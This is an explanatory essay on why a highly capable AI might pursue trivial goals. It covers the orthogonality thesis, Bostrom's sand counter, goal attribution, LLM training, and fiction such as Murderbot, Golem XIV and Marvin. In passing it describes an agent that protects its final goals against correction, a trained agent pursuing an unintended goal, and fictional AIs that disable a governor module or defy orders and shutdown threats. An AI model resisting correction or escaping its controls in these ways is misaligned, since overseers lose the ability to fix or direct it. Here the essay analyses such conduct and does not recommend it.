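# Why a highly capable AI might pursue trivial goals: the gap between capability and motivation

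## What knowledge, capability and motivation mean for an AI

The capabilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are the things it can do, and its motivation, if it has any, is what it does them for. A number of philosophers and AI researchers think a system could be extremely capable and still have a trivial goal, one that seems pointless or petty by ordinary human standards. In people, capability and motivation seem to develop together, and an educated adult usually cares about more than a toddler does. This makes it natural to expect that a machine with more knowledge than any person would care about something at least as worthwhile, but these philosophers and researchers consider that expectation unreliable.

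Suppose an AI could come top in a university ethics exam and design a factory in detail. Its operators give it a budget and a free hand, and it builds a factory that makes sieves and optical counters, ships them to the Philippine island of Boracay, and counts the grains of sand there. If someone asks whether this is a good use of a factory, it gives a thoughtful answer, which is probably no, and keeps counting. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) introduces the sand example and says it is easy to conceive of an AI with that count as its sole fundamental goal. Many people feel that such a machine must have missed something. To explain what it could have missed, we have to distinguish knowledge, capability and motivation, which the word "intelligent" usually groups together.

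### Knowledge, capability and goals

Stored knowledge is information that a system holds and can give back. A cookbook, for example, stores recipes but can't cook. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) discuss a 1921 definition of intelligence as partly the knowledge possessed, and ask whether a library would then count as intelligent. They conclude that knowledge is not sufficient by itself, because a system must also be able to use it effectively for some purpose. They prefer to call information that nobody can use "data".

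Capability is how well a system can bring about outcomes across many tasks, whatever those outcomes are. A locksmith, for example, can use the same skill to open her own front door or a stranger's.

Instrumental intelligence is narrower. Bostrom describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Working out a train journey with four tight connections takes this skill, whatever the purpose of the trip. A good planner may still have little capability. The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives the example of people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes and so can barely act on the world, but who remain full agents in other respects. He places a language model that only outputs text in a similar position, at least until somebody connects it to tools.

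Legg and Hutter's own definition makes intelligence "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had plenty to choose from: according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), they collected and examined more than 70 others. To make theirs precise, they describe an agent and an environment that exchange signals in turns. The agent sends an action. The environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the agent's success in a given environment is

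V = (1/Γ) × E(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in successive rounds, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, Γ is the sum of the weights (γ + γ² + …), and E takes the average over all the ways the exchange could go. No term in the formula stands for what earns the reward. The designer of the environment can attach it to anything.

One example is a guessing game in which a machine tosses two fair coins each round and the player guesses the number of heads. If only right guesses pay, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If only wrong guesses pay, the best policy is to guess zero every time (or two every time), which is wrong in three rounds out of four. The two players behave differently but need the same grasp of the odds. In this sense, instrumental intelligence is neutral between goals. This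 is true by definition and is not a discovery about minds. Whether anything worth calling intelligence is this neutral remains open to dispute.

Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say that nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical effect. An agent needs a goal to do anything with its intelligence. It pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps with another goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which hardly anyone has an urge to do, but which averts trouble that would get in the way of other things. If one of those things is playing the cello, and the cellist plays for no further reason, then playing is a final goal.

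In the sand case, the factory is instrumental, so a competent planner would scrap it if shown a more efficient way to count. The count is the final goal, and information about better uses for factories would not change it in the same way. Knowledge of ethics would not obviously change it either. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a system might give the best available answers to questions about what one ought to do, and write good ethics papers, without caring about any of it.

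### When a system has a goal

All of this assumes that a machine can have goals, which is not obvious. A table, for example, has no goals. What would have to be true of a machine for us to say that it does?

Stuart Armstrong suggests in *General Purpose Intelligence* that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, though he admits this test is informal. If a system ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. We could test the sand counter by taking away its factory, or putting it in charge of a hospital, and seeing whether it goes back to counting sand.

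How well the test works depends on how varied the starting positions are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. During training, the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching that spot would have produced the same behaviour. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old location. An observer who had watched only the training would have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to get the coin.

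The test may also be too generous, since it seems to give a goal to a marble that ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released. Dung's account of goals handles this case better. He says that a system has a goal when there are states that it aims for in many kinds of situation and maintains despite disturbance. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he takes "aims for" to require only that attributing the goal helps to predict, understand or control what the system does. Calling the bottom of the bowl the marble's goal adds nothing to what gravity already explains, so the marble has no goal. A pocket calculator has none either, because there is no state it continuously seeks out. A chess program does have goals, since one often predicts it best by supposing that it is trying to capture the opponent's queen. Dung does not think that this makes goals a fiction of the observer,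 because the attribution picks out real patterns of behaviour.

On this account, saying that a machine "wants" to count sand is a claim about how it behaves across situations, and doesn't imply that it is conscious or feels longing. The account is less useful in practice when the observer doesn't already know the machine's goal. Observers can predict what a chess program will do largely because they know beforehand what it is for, but with a large neural network in unfamiliar surroundings, they are still trying to find out the goal.

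Dung also distinguishes levels of control. In habitual control, a system has learned which actions tend to be rewarded in which situations, and repeats them. In goal-directed control, it represents how valuable different outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them, and uses both to choose. A commuter who drives to her old office by mistake is acting out of habit, even though her goal is to reach the new one. A machine might count sand out of habit, because counting was rewarded in training. To build a factory for counting sand, it would need something closer to goal-directed control. Nicholas Shea would also require mechanisms that help give an AI system unity of purpose before calling it an agent.

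The hardest case, and an important one for present-day AI, is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Dung holds that the best way to predict what a sufficiently complex model of this sort will do is to attribute to it the goal of accurate text prediction. This is hard to reconcile with what he says about the calculator. A pure predictor continues whatever text it receives and does nothing to make its predictions more accurate, such as steering the conversation towards words that are easy to predict. Dung also reports Patrick Butlin's claim that systems trained purely by supervised learning (roughly, by matching given examples) cannot, in principle, have goals.

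Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work with the Claude models at the AI company Anthropic, compare a language model to an author in *The Persona Selection Model*. They gave a model the opening of a story in which Linda wants a job reference from her ex-colleague David. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm reference. The model has to represent David's ambition to write this, but the ambition is David's. They leave open whether anything besides the characters has goals, and describe views ranging from one on which the underlying model is a neutral simulation engine to one on which it is an alien agent that plays its characters for its own purposes.

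### How a language model gets its knowledge and its conduct

Developers build a language model in stages, and the order matters for the sand-counter puzzle.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then produce a base model through pretraining, in which the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. Where the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network. The process repeats over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Predicting text well requires a great deal of knowledge. Marks and colleagues give the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and starts on a worked solution, which the model can continue correctly only if it has learned the method of long multiplication.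 It learns chess, common-sense physics and presumably moral philosophy in the same way.

A base model can pass for a rough assistant even though it is only predicting text. Developers used to give it a document laid out as a conversation with a helpful assistant, sometimes preceded by fourteen sample conversations, and let it predict the assistant's next reply.

Developers add post-training to get reliable conduct. They may show the model further examples of the behaviour they want, and they also use reinforcement learning, which scores each output and makes high-scoring kinds of output more frequent. The score, called the reward signal, sometimes reflects what human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check on whether the answer is right. Legg and Hutter liken reward to the treats people use to train animals. The comparison is apt because treats shape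 behaviour without the trainer explaining what they want. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent's goal is by definition to maximise reward, but a trained model may have a different goal. The agent in the coin experiment, for example, was trained by a process that favoured collecting coins, but it learned to prefer a place instead.

To a first approximation, the model learns what it knows in pretraining and how to behave in post-training. An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows the gap between the two. They wrote a user's message that proposes flipping a coin to choose between two tasks, and ended it just before the result. In one version, heads meant calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the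 time. Across 50 such messages, built from five tasks the model favours and five it disfavours, it leaned systematically towards the favoured one. Its base model typically stayed at around 50%. Pretraining had given both models what they needed to understand the tasks, and the lean came later, in post-training. The comparison is clean, but it covers one model and one kind of message, and the company that makes the model ran the test.

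The approximation fails in both directions, because post-training also adds capability and pretraining also shapes conduct. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. It is uncertain how much post-training teaches from scratch. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. They also cite a study in which small models seemed to acquire real skill at chess puzzles through post-training. As for conduct, Claude has written about why "our ancestors" craved sugar, and it is hard to believe that anyone trained it to write as if it had human ancestors. Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly selects and refines a character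 from the many that the model learned to imitate in pretraining.

None of the stages includes a step designed to make the model's knowledge of what is worthwhile determine what it pursues. That influence might still arise, since the characters in human writing often act on what they know.

### Possible, likely, lasting

People who argue about the sand counter often have different questions in mind, and they easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

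Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis addresses only whether a system such as a highly intelligent sand counter is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human intellect) whatever goal one chooses. Armstrong separates whether a highly intelligent agent with a given goal can exist in theory from whether people could build one, and he declines to claim that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops. One real sand counter would prove that such a system is possible, but it would give us very little evidence about how often to expect another.

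How likely anyone is to build a highly capable AI with trivial goals depends on what developers do. Armstrong says the first advanced AIs will come from particular teams with particular methods and aims, which will probably cover only a small part of the range of possible goals. Bostrom thought in 2012 that simple goals such as counting would be easier to give an AI than human-like values. That is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal out by hand, but much less clear for a language model, which is first trained on a vast amount of text reflecting human concerns. One can also accept that an amoral superintelligence is possible but consider it improbable. Dung discusses an argument of this kind, drawn from Peter Railton, that learning to respond to moral considerations is closely connected to learning to solve problems in general.

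Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to keep its present final goals, because if the sand counter came to care about something else, fewer grains would get counted. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt a final goal of honouring its commitments so that others will make deals with it. Developers could also train the goal away, since they go on adjusting models after release. How long a goal lasts can matter more than how often it turns up, because a rare petty goal that a very capable system protects against correction could do far more damage than one that appears in many models but disappears at the next round of training.

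## Stories about powerful minds that want small things

The sand counter and the better-known paperclip maker are hypothetical, and philosophers usually describe them in only a few sentences. Novelists and television writers describe such minds at greater length. They give their machines jobs, histories and companions, so a reader can ask what else the machine cares about, or whether it would carry on if nobody wanted it to. Some of these characters have a petty taste among larger concerns, some want only to do the job their makers built them for, and others do a petty job that they don't care about at all. In one case the machines lose interest in the purpose their makers gave them.

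### A petty taste among larger concerns

The narrator of Naomi Kritzer's short story "Cat Pictures Please" (2015) is a search engine that has become conscious without its programmers noticing. It knew as soon as it woke up that it wanted cat pictures. It also knows where its users live, where they work and what frightens them. Steffen, in *Hugo Short Story Review*, highlights the premise that a search engine doesn't have to be an AI to find what people search for, but does to find what they need.

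Like the sand counter, the narrator has enormous knowledge and a silly wish. But it also wants to help people, and it spends most of the story trying. According to Writing Atlas' plot summary of *Cat Pictures Please*, it consults numerous religious codes for guidance. The commandment against coveting is easy for it to follow because it wants only pictures of people's cats, not the cats themselves. It then picks a few users and tries to improve their lives.

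King, in *Kindness Constructed in Technology*, treats the pictures as what the AI demands in exchange for its help, and the narrator does say that pictures are all it asks in return. But people post cat pictures whether or not an AI helps them, so helping people and seeing cat pictures look more like separate final goals. Kritzer separates them clearly in *Catfishing on CatNet* (2019), a novel she developed from the same premise. In the opening chapter, which the publisher Macmillan has put online, the AI says its two favourite things to do are helping people and looking at cat pictures. It particularly likes helping people who take a lot of cat pictures. It has also spent a week analysing data from washing machines, and by the end of the chapter it wishes somebody knew it as well as it knows everyone else.

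The short story's narrator has a harmless taste for cats, but its wish to help people is more worrying. When it fails to reform a compulsive shopper, it thinks how much better things would go if she let it run her life for a week. It would pay her bills and arrange therapy. Someone who worried only about petty goals in AI would overlook the danger in this wish to help.

Martha Wells's Murderbot, which narrates *All Systems Red* (2017) and its sequels, is a security unit made of machine parts and cloned human tissue. A company rents it out to survey teams on other planets, and a device called a governor module forces it to obey. Murderbot hacks the module and, as it remarks in the first book's opening sentence, could then become a mass murderer. Instead, it discovers the company's entertainment feed and spends a little under 35,000 hours, or about four years of days and nights, on serials,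 films, books, plays and music.

How a mind spends its time is a poor guide to what matters to it. A firefighter may spend most of a shift waiting, but nobody infers that she took the job for the waiting. From its viewing log alone, Murderbot would seem to care only about television, but it keeps doing its job, and in the opening chapter it rescues two scientists from a huge creature that attacks them out of the ground. In *Artificial Condition* (2018), it travels to the site of an old massacre to find out whether it killed the people there.

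We learn little from a powerful mind's trivial desire until we know what else it wants and which desire it puts first when they conflict. Murderbot will stop watching its serials when its clients are in danger, but the sand counter, as Bostrom describes it, has no other final goal that would give it a reason to stop.

### Wanting only the job

The British sitcom *Red Dwarf*, set on a mining spaceship, has a talking toaster as a minor character. In the 1991 episode "White Hole", the service robot Kryten repairs the toaster and uses it to test a way of restoring the lost intelligence of the ship's computer, Holly. The toaster immediately starts offering people toast. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, the crew need considerable effort to make clear that nobody wants bread, toast, waffles or anything similar. Kryten then treats Holly, who appears to become a genius. When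 she invites the toaster to ask her anything, it asks whether she would like some toast.

Once Holly has turned down everything the toaster can heat, it asks why the read-out gave her IQ as 12,000 when it should have been 6,000. Holly had not noticed this, despite her new intelligence. The treatment has gone wrong, and she has only minutes to live. The toaster can spot an anomaly and ask a sensible question about it, but this doesn't change what it wants. Its mind is still fairly modest, though. The episode puts the vast intelligence in one machine and the petty goal in another, so it is a weaker precedent for the sand counter than it first seems. Holly's new intellect also doesn't give her any obvious concern for others. She switches herself off to save her remaining minutes, and the whole ship loses power with her.

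*Artificial Intelligence*, an article on *Red Dwarf*'s official website, observes that making toast is not enough for the show's toaster, which also wants somebody to eat the toast. If its only goal were to make toast, the crew could satisfy it by leaving it alone with a sack of bread. The coin experiment involved the same kind of ambiguity, between getting the coin and reaching its usual spot.

According to the same article, the toaster sometimes wonders whether there is more to life than heating bread, but this doesn't change it. Other machines in the series respond differently. Kryten's nanobots, microscopic robots that repair his body, have just enough intellect to realise that the universe contains more than repairs, so they get bored and escape, though they end up rebuilding things anyway on a grander scale. A pair of intelligent shoes tires of walking to and from the pub and wants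 to see the world. A viewer could therefore cite *Red Dwarf* to argue either that a little reflection changes a narrow goal or that it doesn't.

Wanting only to perform one's function is not always petty. King's essay also discusses Annalee Newitz's "When Robot and Crow Saved East St. Louis" (2018), in which the US Centers for Disease Control sends a robot around the city to look for signs of epidemics. The agency closes the programme, but the robot keeps looking. Its crow friends find early signs of an outbreak, and it passes the data to a local nonprofit, which saves a number of lives. Like the toaster, the robot keeps doing its job when nobody is asking it to. We admire the robot and laugh at the toaster because disease matters more than toast. Unlike the toaster, the robot also develops wider interests during the story, learning a crow language and befriending a homeless girl.

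### Doing a petty job without wanting it

Marvin, the robot in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979), says he has a brain the size of a planet. The crew of his spaceship send him to fetch two hitchhikers from an entry bay. He goes, but complains that the errand gives him no job satisfaction. In a 2014 episode of the animated series *Rick and Morty*, the inventor Rick builds a small robot at the breakfast table. It asks what its purpose is, and he tells it to pass the butter. It does so, and when it asks again and gets much the same answer, it looks down at its hands and says, "Oh my God."

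Both robots do trivial things, but neither does them for their own sake, so neither has a trivial goal. Rick wants the butter, and the robot has only been assigned to pass it. Its dismay only makes sense if it has some standard by which the assignment falls short. The robot agrees with the viewer that the job is petty, whereas the sand counter would see nothing to be dismayed about.

To tell whether a character has a goal or only an assignment, we can imagine that someone withdraws the order. Rick's robot would presumably be relieved if he no longer wanted butter. The toaster in *Red Dwarf* would still offer the crew crumpets if they told it that it didn't have to, because it wants to make them.

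Adams puts both kinds of machine on one ship. Marvin has to walk through doors made by the same company that made him, and he can't stand them. The doors have a sunny disposition and a trivial goal. They enjoy opening for people and are satisfied when they close again.

Someone who only watches a machine at work could easily confuse the two cases. People ask current language models to reword emails and think up names for cats, but a small request doesn't show that the model has a small goal. The cases also call for different remedies. A harder problem would at least use more of Marvin's brain, but giving one to the sand counter would achieve nothing unless solving it helped with the count.

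Marvin causes harm despite his indifference. Towards the end of the first novel, bored and depressed, he plugs himself into a police spacecraft's computer and explains his view of the universe to it. The computer kills itself, and the police officers who depend on it for life support die too, though Marvin had no goal of killing anyone.

In the sequel, *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), the ship's computer has the opposite problem. Arthur Dent, an Englishman, is tired of the imitation tea from the drinks machine, so he explains to it at length what tea is. The machine asks the ship's computer for help. When a hostile spacecraft attacks, the computer is so busy working out how to make tea that it has no capacity left to defend the ship. Arthur gets the best tea he has ever tasted, and the crew survive by other means.

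Marvin's errand uses almost none of his ability, whereas making tea takes up all of the computer's capacity. The computer seems to want to give a passenger what he asked for, and nothing suggests that it wants tea for its own sake. That is a reasonable goal for a ship's computer, but it fails to weigh the request against the survival of everyone on board. A system with respectable goals could thus devote vast resources to something trivial because it gave one request too much weight, and an observer might mistake it for a sand counter.

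### Losing interest in the assigned purpose

In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), the makers of a computer consider its purpose enormously important, but the computer thinks it unworthy of attention. The Pentagon builds a series of ever more intelligent computers to direct its military strategy. When officials ask the fourteenth Golem to help prepare the annual plans for nuclear attack, it says that American military supremacy doesn't interest it, and it doesn't change its position when they threaten to dismantle it. The army eventually lends it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures on human evolution and the future of intelligence. The fictional foreword describes the computers as philosophers and puts their cost to the United States at 276 billion dollars.

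Lem's engineers had tried to prevent this. They built the national interest, the principles of the Constitution and obedience to the President into the machines, rather than teaching them ethics as one teaches a child. Evolution builds in the sexual urge in the same way, and nobody can abolish it by an act of will. Officials ridiculed a professor called Patch for warning, correctly, that a sufficiently advanced computer might cross an "axiological threshold" and question every value instilled in it.

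Lem's novel comes close to the common expectation that a great intellect will want something worthy of it. One of his witnesses tells an inquiry that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. But his machines leave their purpose for different things. Golem XII measures a general's intelligence, refuses to work with him, and then insults three members of a Senate commission. Supermaster, the Army's own prototype, tells Congress that geopolitical problems are insignificant compared with the question of what exists, and that universal disarmament is the best guarantee of peace. Honest Annie, the most powerful of them, completes nine months of education and stops answering anyone. Only Supermaster sounds as if it has improved morally. At most, these machines support the general rule that a very intelligent system may abandon its makers' goals, which is less comforting than the idea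 that it will adopt better ones.

Lem compares the early computers to insects, which obey their instincts, and the later ones to people, who can revise what they have learned. This explains how Golem XIV can drop its goals. It also needs a reason to drop them, and it has one because it finds the military's requirements logically inconsistent. That is believable, since orders to serve the national interest, uphold the Constitution and obey the President are likely to conflict. Counting sand involves no such conflict, so a reader could accept Lem's whole account of Golem XIV and still expect the sand counter to go on counting.

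### What a story can show

A story can make it easy to conceive of a mind whose abilities far exceed its ambitions. This helps answer someone who thinks the description is nonsense, like "married bachelor", but it doesn't establish that such a mind is possible. A novelist can write that a character has discovered the largest prime number. Euclid proved that there is no such number, but readers can still follow the plot because they never have to work through the character's proof.

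Stories about superintelligence have a similar gap, because a writer who is not superintelligent has to write the character's lines. Lem wrote Golem's lectures himself. *Red Dwarf* conveyed Holly's genius with a number on a read-out. The audience takes the writers' word that these minds are vastly intelligent, so it never sees in detail how that intelligence would coexist with a love of toast or a loss of interest in war.

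Stories are even weaker evidence of what is likely. Writers choose a combination of capability and goals because it is funny or moving, and they have less reason to write an episode about a toaster with sensible priorities. Counting the fictional machines that keep their goals and those that outgrow them would therefore measure writers' tastes.

Stories can suggest a distinction between being intelligent and wanting things. Phil, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes reading two of Terry Pratchett's comic fantasies with AI in mind. In *Feet of Clay*, people use golems as we use industrial robots, assuming that golems feel nothing. Then some golems make another golem, which suggests that they wanted something all along. In *Thief of Time*, the Auditors, almost emotionless beings who keep the universe in order, give themselves human bodies and start to have appetites.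 Their new wants come from the bodies and not from any gain in intellect, a possibility that is easy to miss if one thinks only about how clever a machine is. Phil says he did not learn from the book whether an AI could want anything, but reading it got him thinking about the question.

Heffernan (2023) argues in *Orga is not Mecha* that people in the AI industry have mistaken fiction for science. She traces the fear of machines taking over to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society destroys all the inventions of the previous 271 years in case machines evolve and become its masters. Butler explained in a later preface that he meant the Erewhonians' debate about machines as an example of a misused analogy. Yet Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* in 1951 when he wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. His wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote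 in the 1960s that it was sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously.

Heffernan describes how Good and Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Kubrick said that most advanced computer theorists believed emotions such as fear, love and envy would inevitably develop in a computer that was more intelligent than people and could learn from experience. The film's computer, HAL 9000, reflects this belief, and Heffernan says that researchers have treated HAL as a holy grail ever since. If she is right, an untested assumption about how intelligence relates to motivation passed from scientists into a film, and the film then helped shape what later scientists hoped to build.

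She also argues that the fear of rogue machines is a psychological displacement, which lets people in the industry worry about a malevolent AI instead of facing the environmental and social damage the industry is doing now.

Heffernan is right that a story is no evidence that its events will happen. This is also true of reassuring stories, so Golem XIV's turn to philosophy is no reason to expect the same of a real military AI. But the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. In the passage she quotes, Turing argues that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and he uses *Erewhon* only to illustrate the outcome. His reasons may be poor, but pointing to the novel doesn't answer them. The displacement theory has the same limitation, because a fear can be both convenient for the people who hold it and justified. And some of the evidence that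 AI systems pursue unintended goals, such as the coin experiment, doesn't come from fiction.

Heffernan's criticism also has less force against someone who uses stories to clarify concepts. In the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), a robot boy named David believes a fairy can make him real because he has heard the story of Pinocchio, and she thinks the industry makes the same mistake. A reader who asks how Marvin differs from the toaster isn't making that mistake, because the difference between an assignment and a goal would be just as useful if neither character had been invented.

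Fiction might also influence AI systems directly. Kritzer's narrator admires a Bruce Sterling story in which, as Writing Atlas summarises it, a benevolent AI directs people to do each other kindnesses, and it hopes to do the same. Language models learn from text that includes fiction, and if Marks and colleagues are right about where a trained model's character comes from, a model might pick up some of its conduct from Marvin or HAL. In that case, researchers would have to study the model itself to find out how much the stories affected its behaviour.

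## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

Most philosophers who argue that a highly intelligent mind could have a petty goal start from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom put forward in 2012. In his words, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He claims that, on a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. An agent whose final goal is to count grains of sand, for example, could have very little intelligence or be more intelligent than any person.

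Bostrom writes "more or less any" level of intelligence and "more or less any" goal because he allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold very complicated motives. An agent may also need some processing power before a goal counts as its own, because the goal has to guide its decisions and not just be stored. And a mind that can alter itself may not keep the same combination of intelligence and goals. For example, a brilliant mind that urgently wants to be stupid may soon make itself stupid.

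Armstrong thinks the thesis is false if taken literally, and he defends a narrower version. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, since an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly act on it. He claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He doesn't argue separately for less intelligent agents, because one can always make an agent less intelligent. The goal may even be impossible to achieve. For example, an intelligent agent could try to disprove a basic rule of classical logic, and Armstrong remarks that mathematicians have occasionally tried something equivalent.

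*Orthogonality Thesis*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that if making paperclips is a problem an intelligent system could solve, then some possible agent has paperclips as its goal and solves it. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself. If every possible paperclip maker had to avoid thinking about why it made paperclips, and was less intelligent as a result, the weak form would still be true but the strong form would be false.

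### Hume on belief and desire

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. The belief that rain is coming makes a woman take her umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If he was right, an agent intelligent enough to discover which things are worth doing might still not want to do them.

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by what should change when they don't match the world. Suppose a man believes there is milk in his fridge, and opens it to find none. His belief is wrong and he should drop it. If he wants milk in the fridge and finds none, his desire isn't wrong, and he has a reason to go to the shop. On this view, new information could show the sand counter that it has miscounted, but no fact about the beach could show that its desire to count is false.

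Not everyone accepts Hume's theory. For example, a woman might remember that she promised to visit her uncle and go, although she would much rather stay at home. Hume's critics think her belief that she ought to go could have been enough to motivate her. His followers reply that she must have wanted to keep her promises all along. It is hard to see what observation would decide between them, since both explanations fit her behavior.

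Bostrom therefore describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong. First, beliefs might motivate an agent, but less strongly than some standing desire. The sand counter might be partly motivated by its belief that people need the factory more, but keep counting because its desire to count is always stronger. Second, an agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate on their own. Third, a mind might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, so a theory of how beliefs and desires interact wouldn't apply to it.

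Bostrom needs only one of these arguments to work, because the thesis is about what is possible. The overriding desire is the easiest to imagine, since people already ignore their moral beliefs when they want something badly enough. The argument that an agent might never acquire the relevant beliefs is weaker for a machine that deals with people. To get permission to dig up a beach, the sand counter would have to predict what the islanders would consider wrong, so it would need to know a good deal about morality. But it might know this only as information about the islanders, just as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids.

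Bostrom also separates intelligence from a richer notion of reason. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be superb at prediction and planning, for example when scheduling his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, a philosopher who denies that a fully rational agent could devote itself to counting grains of sand may be right about the word "rational". But as Yudkowsky says of narrow definitions of intelligence, choosing a different word for the machine wouldn't reduce what it could do.

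### A planner that can serve any goal

Bostrom supports the thesis by observing that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. One can set out the argument in steps:

1. A planner has to predict what each available plan would lead to, and to score the outcomes it predicts.
2. It can make the predictions without knowing how it will score them.
3. Its designer can supply any scoring rule that the planner is able to compute.
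4. So the same skill at prediction and search could serve more or less any goal.

A standard rule for such a planner is to choose the act with the highest expected utility:

choose the act a that maximises Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the planner takes action a, and U(o) is the outcome's score, or utility. The Σ means the planner multiplies each outcome's probability by its score and adds up the results.

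Suppose two planners have exactly the same beliefs, but one scores plans by the expected number of titanium cubes it will make and the other by the expected number of patients it will treat. Plan A has a 0.9 probability of producing 1,000 cubes, and otherwise produces nothing. Plan B has a 0.8 probability of treating 500 patients, and otherwise treats nobody. The first planner prefers A, which it scores at 900 to B's 0, while the second prefers B, which it scores at 400 to A's 0.

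Both planners then learn more about the world. They discover that plan A depends on an unreliable furnace, which cuts the plan's probability of success to 0.3. They also find plan C, which would produce 2,000 cubes with a probability of 0.95.

| Plan | Expected result | Cube-scorer | Patient-scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at first | 1,000 cubes × 0.9 | 900 | 0 |
| B | 500 patients × 0.8 | 0 | 400 |
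| A, after learning more | 1,000 cubes × 0.3 | 300 | 0 |
| C, after learning more | 2,000 cubes × 0.95 | 1,900 | 0 |

The cube-scorer moves to C and never to B. Without C, it would have stayed with the unreliable furnace, since 300 is more than 0. If that furnace had no chance of working, the cube-scorer would have been indifferent between the furnace (A) and the hospital (B). It would treat patients only if it learned that this led to cubes, perhaps because grateful patients would build it a better furnace.

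In this planner, facts affect P but never U, so learning can't give it a new final goal. This is because the designer kept P and U separate, and the argument assumes that an intelligent system could work this way. Armstrong admits that the thesis would be trivially true of an AI with a utility function that programmers could simply replace. He adds that many designs, including neural networks, are not based on a utility function, and neither are humans.

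A researcher who writes as Beren explains in *Orthogonality is expensive* why developers often build systems that don't separate capability from motivation. Planning every step from scratch takes enormous computation. A system trained to act out of habit, in Dung's sense, needs much less, but it copes poorly with unfamiliar situations.

A system like the postman may also lack the knowledge that another goal would require. According to a forum summary of *Orthogonality is expensive*, such a system doesn't have to learn about features of its surroundings that don't affect its reward. So we can't assume that a trained network would be equally good at something else if somebody changed its goal. This doesn't rule out any particular goal for AI systems in general, however. One commenter on the summary points out that the thesis requires only that for each goal, some possible system pursues it,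 not that a single system would accept every goal.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor objects that agents may not divide neatly into values and beliefs. An animal with too simple a brain for social life is unlikely to have the values of a social animal, and one that can't do mathematics won't love elegant proofs. She also thinks that goals may need translating when an agent's picture of the world changes. Once the sand counter knows enough about beaches, it has to decide whether a sliver of shell is a grain of sand, and its original goal may not settle the question. Whatever it decides, it would presumably go on counting something on Boracay. Taylor is objecting to the strong form of the thesis. She says that agents like the paperclip maker seem possible, and she rejects the idea that all intelligent agents end up with the same goal.

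### From cubes for pay to cubes for their own sake

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an argument that doesn't require a separate utility function. It appears in *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies their book about superintelligence, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some possible mind could make tiny titanium cubes very efficiently if somebody paid it enough.
2. To do this, it would have to work out which actions lead to the most cubes.
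3. In another possible mind, the same calculations could control action directly, without any payment.
4. So a mind could make cubes for their own sake, and do it just as well.

In one thought experiment, a person desperately needs to sell cubes to feed her family. She may find cubes boring, but she won't give them up unless something else would feed the family too. In Yudkowsky's version, aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make paperclips, and they wouldn't forget to eat, because starving workers make fewer paperclips. He excludes goals that nobody could achieve at any price, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

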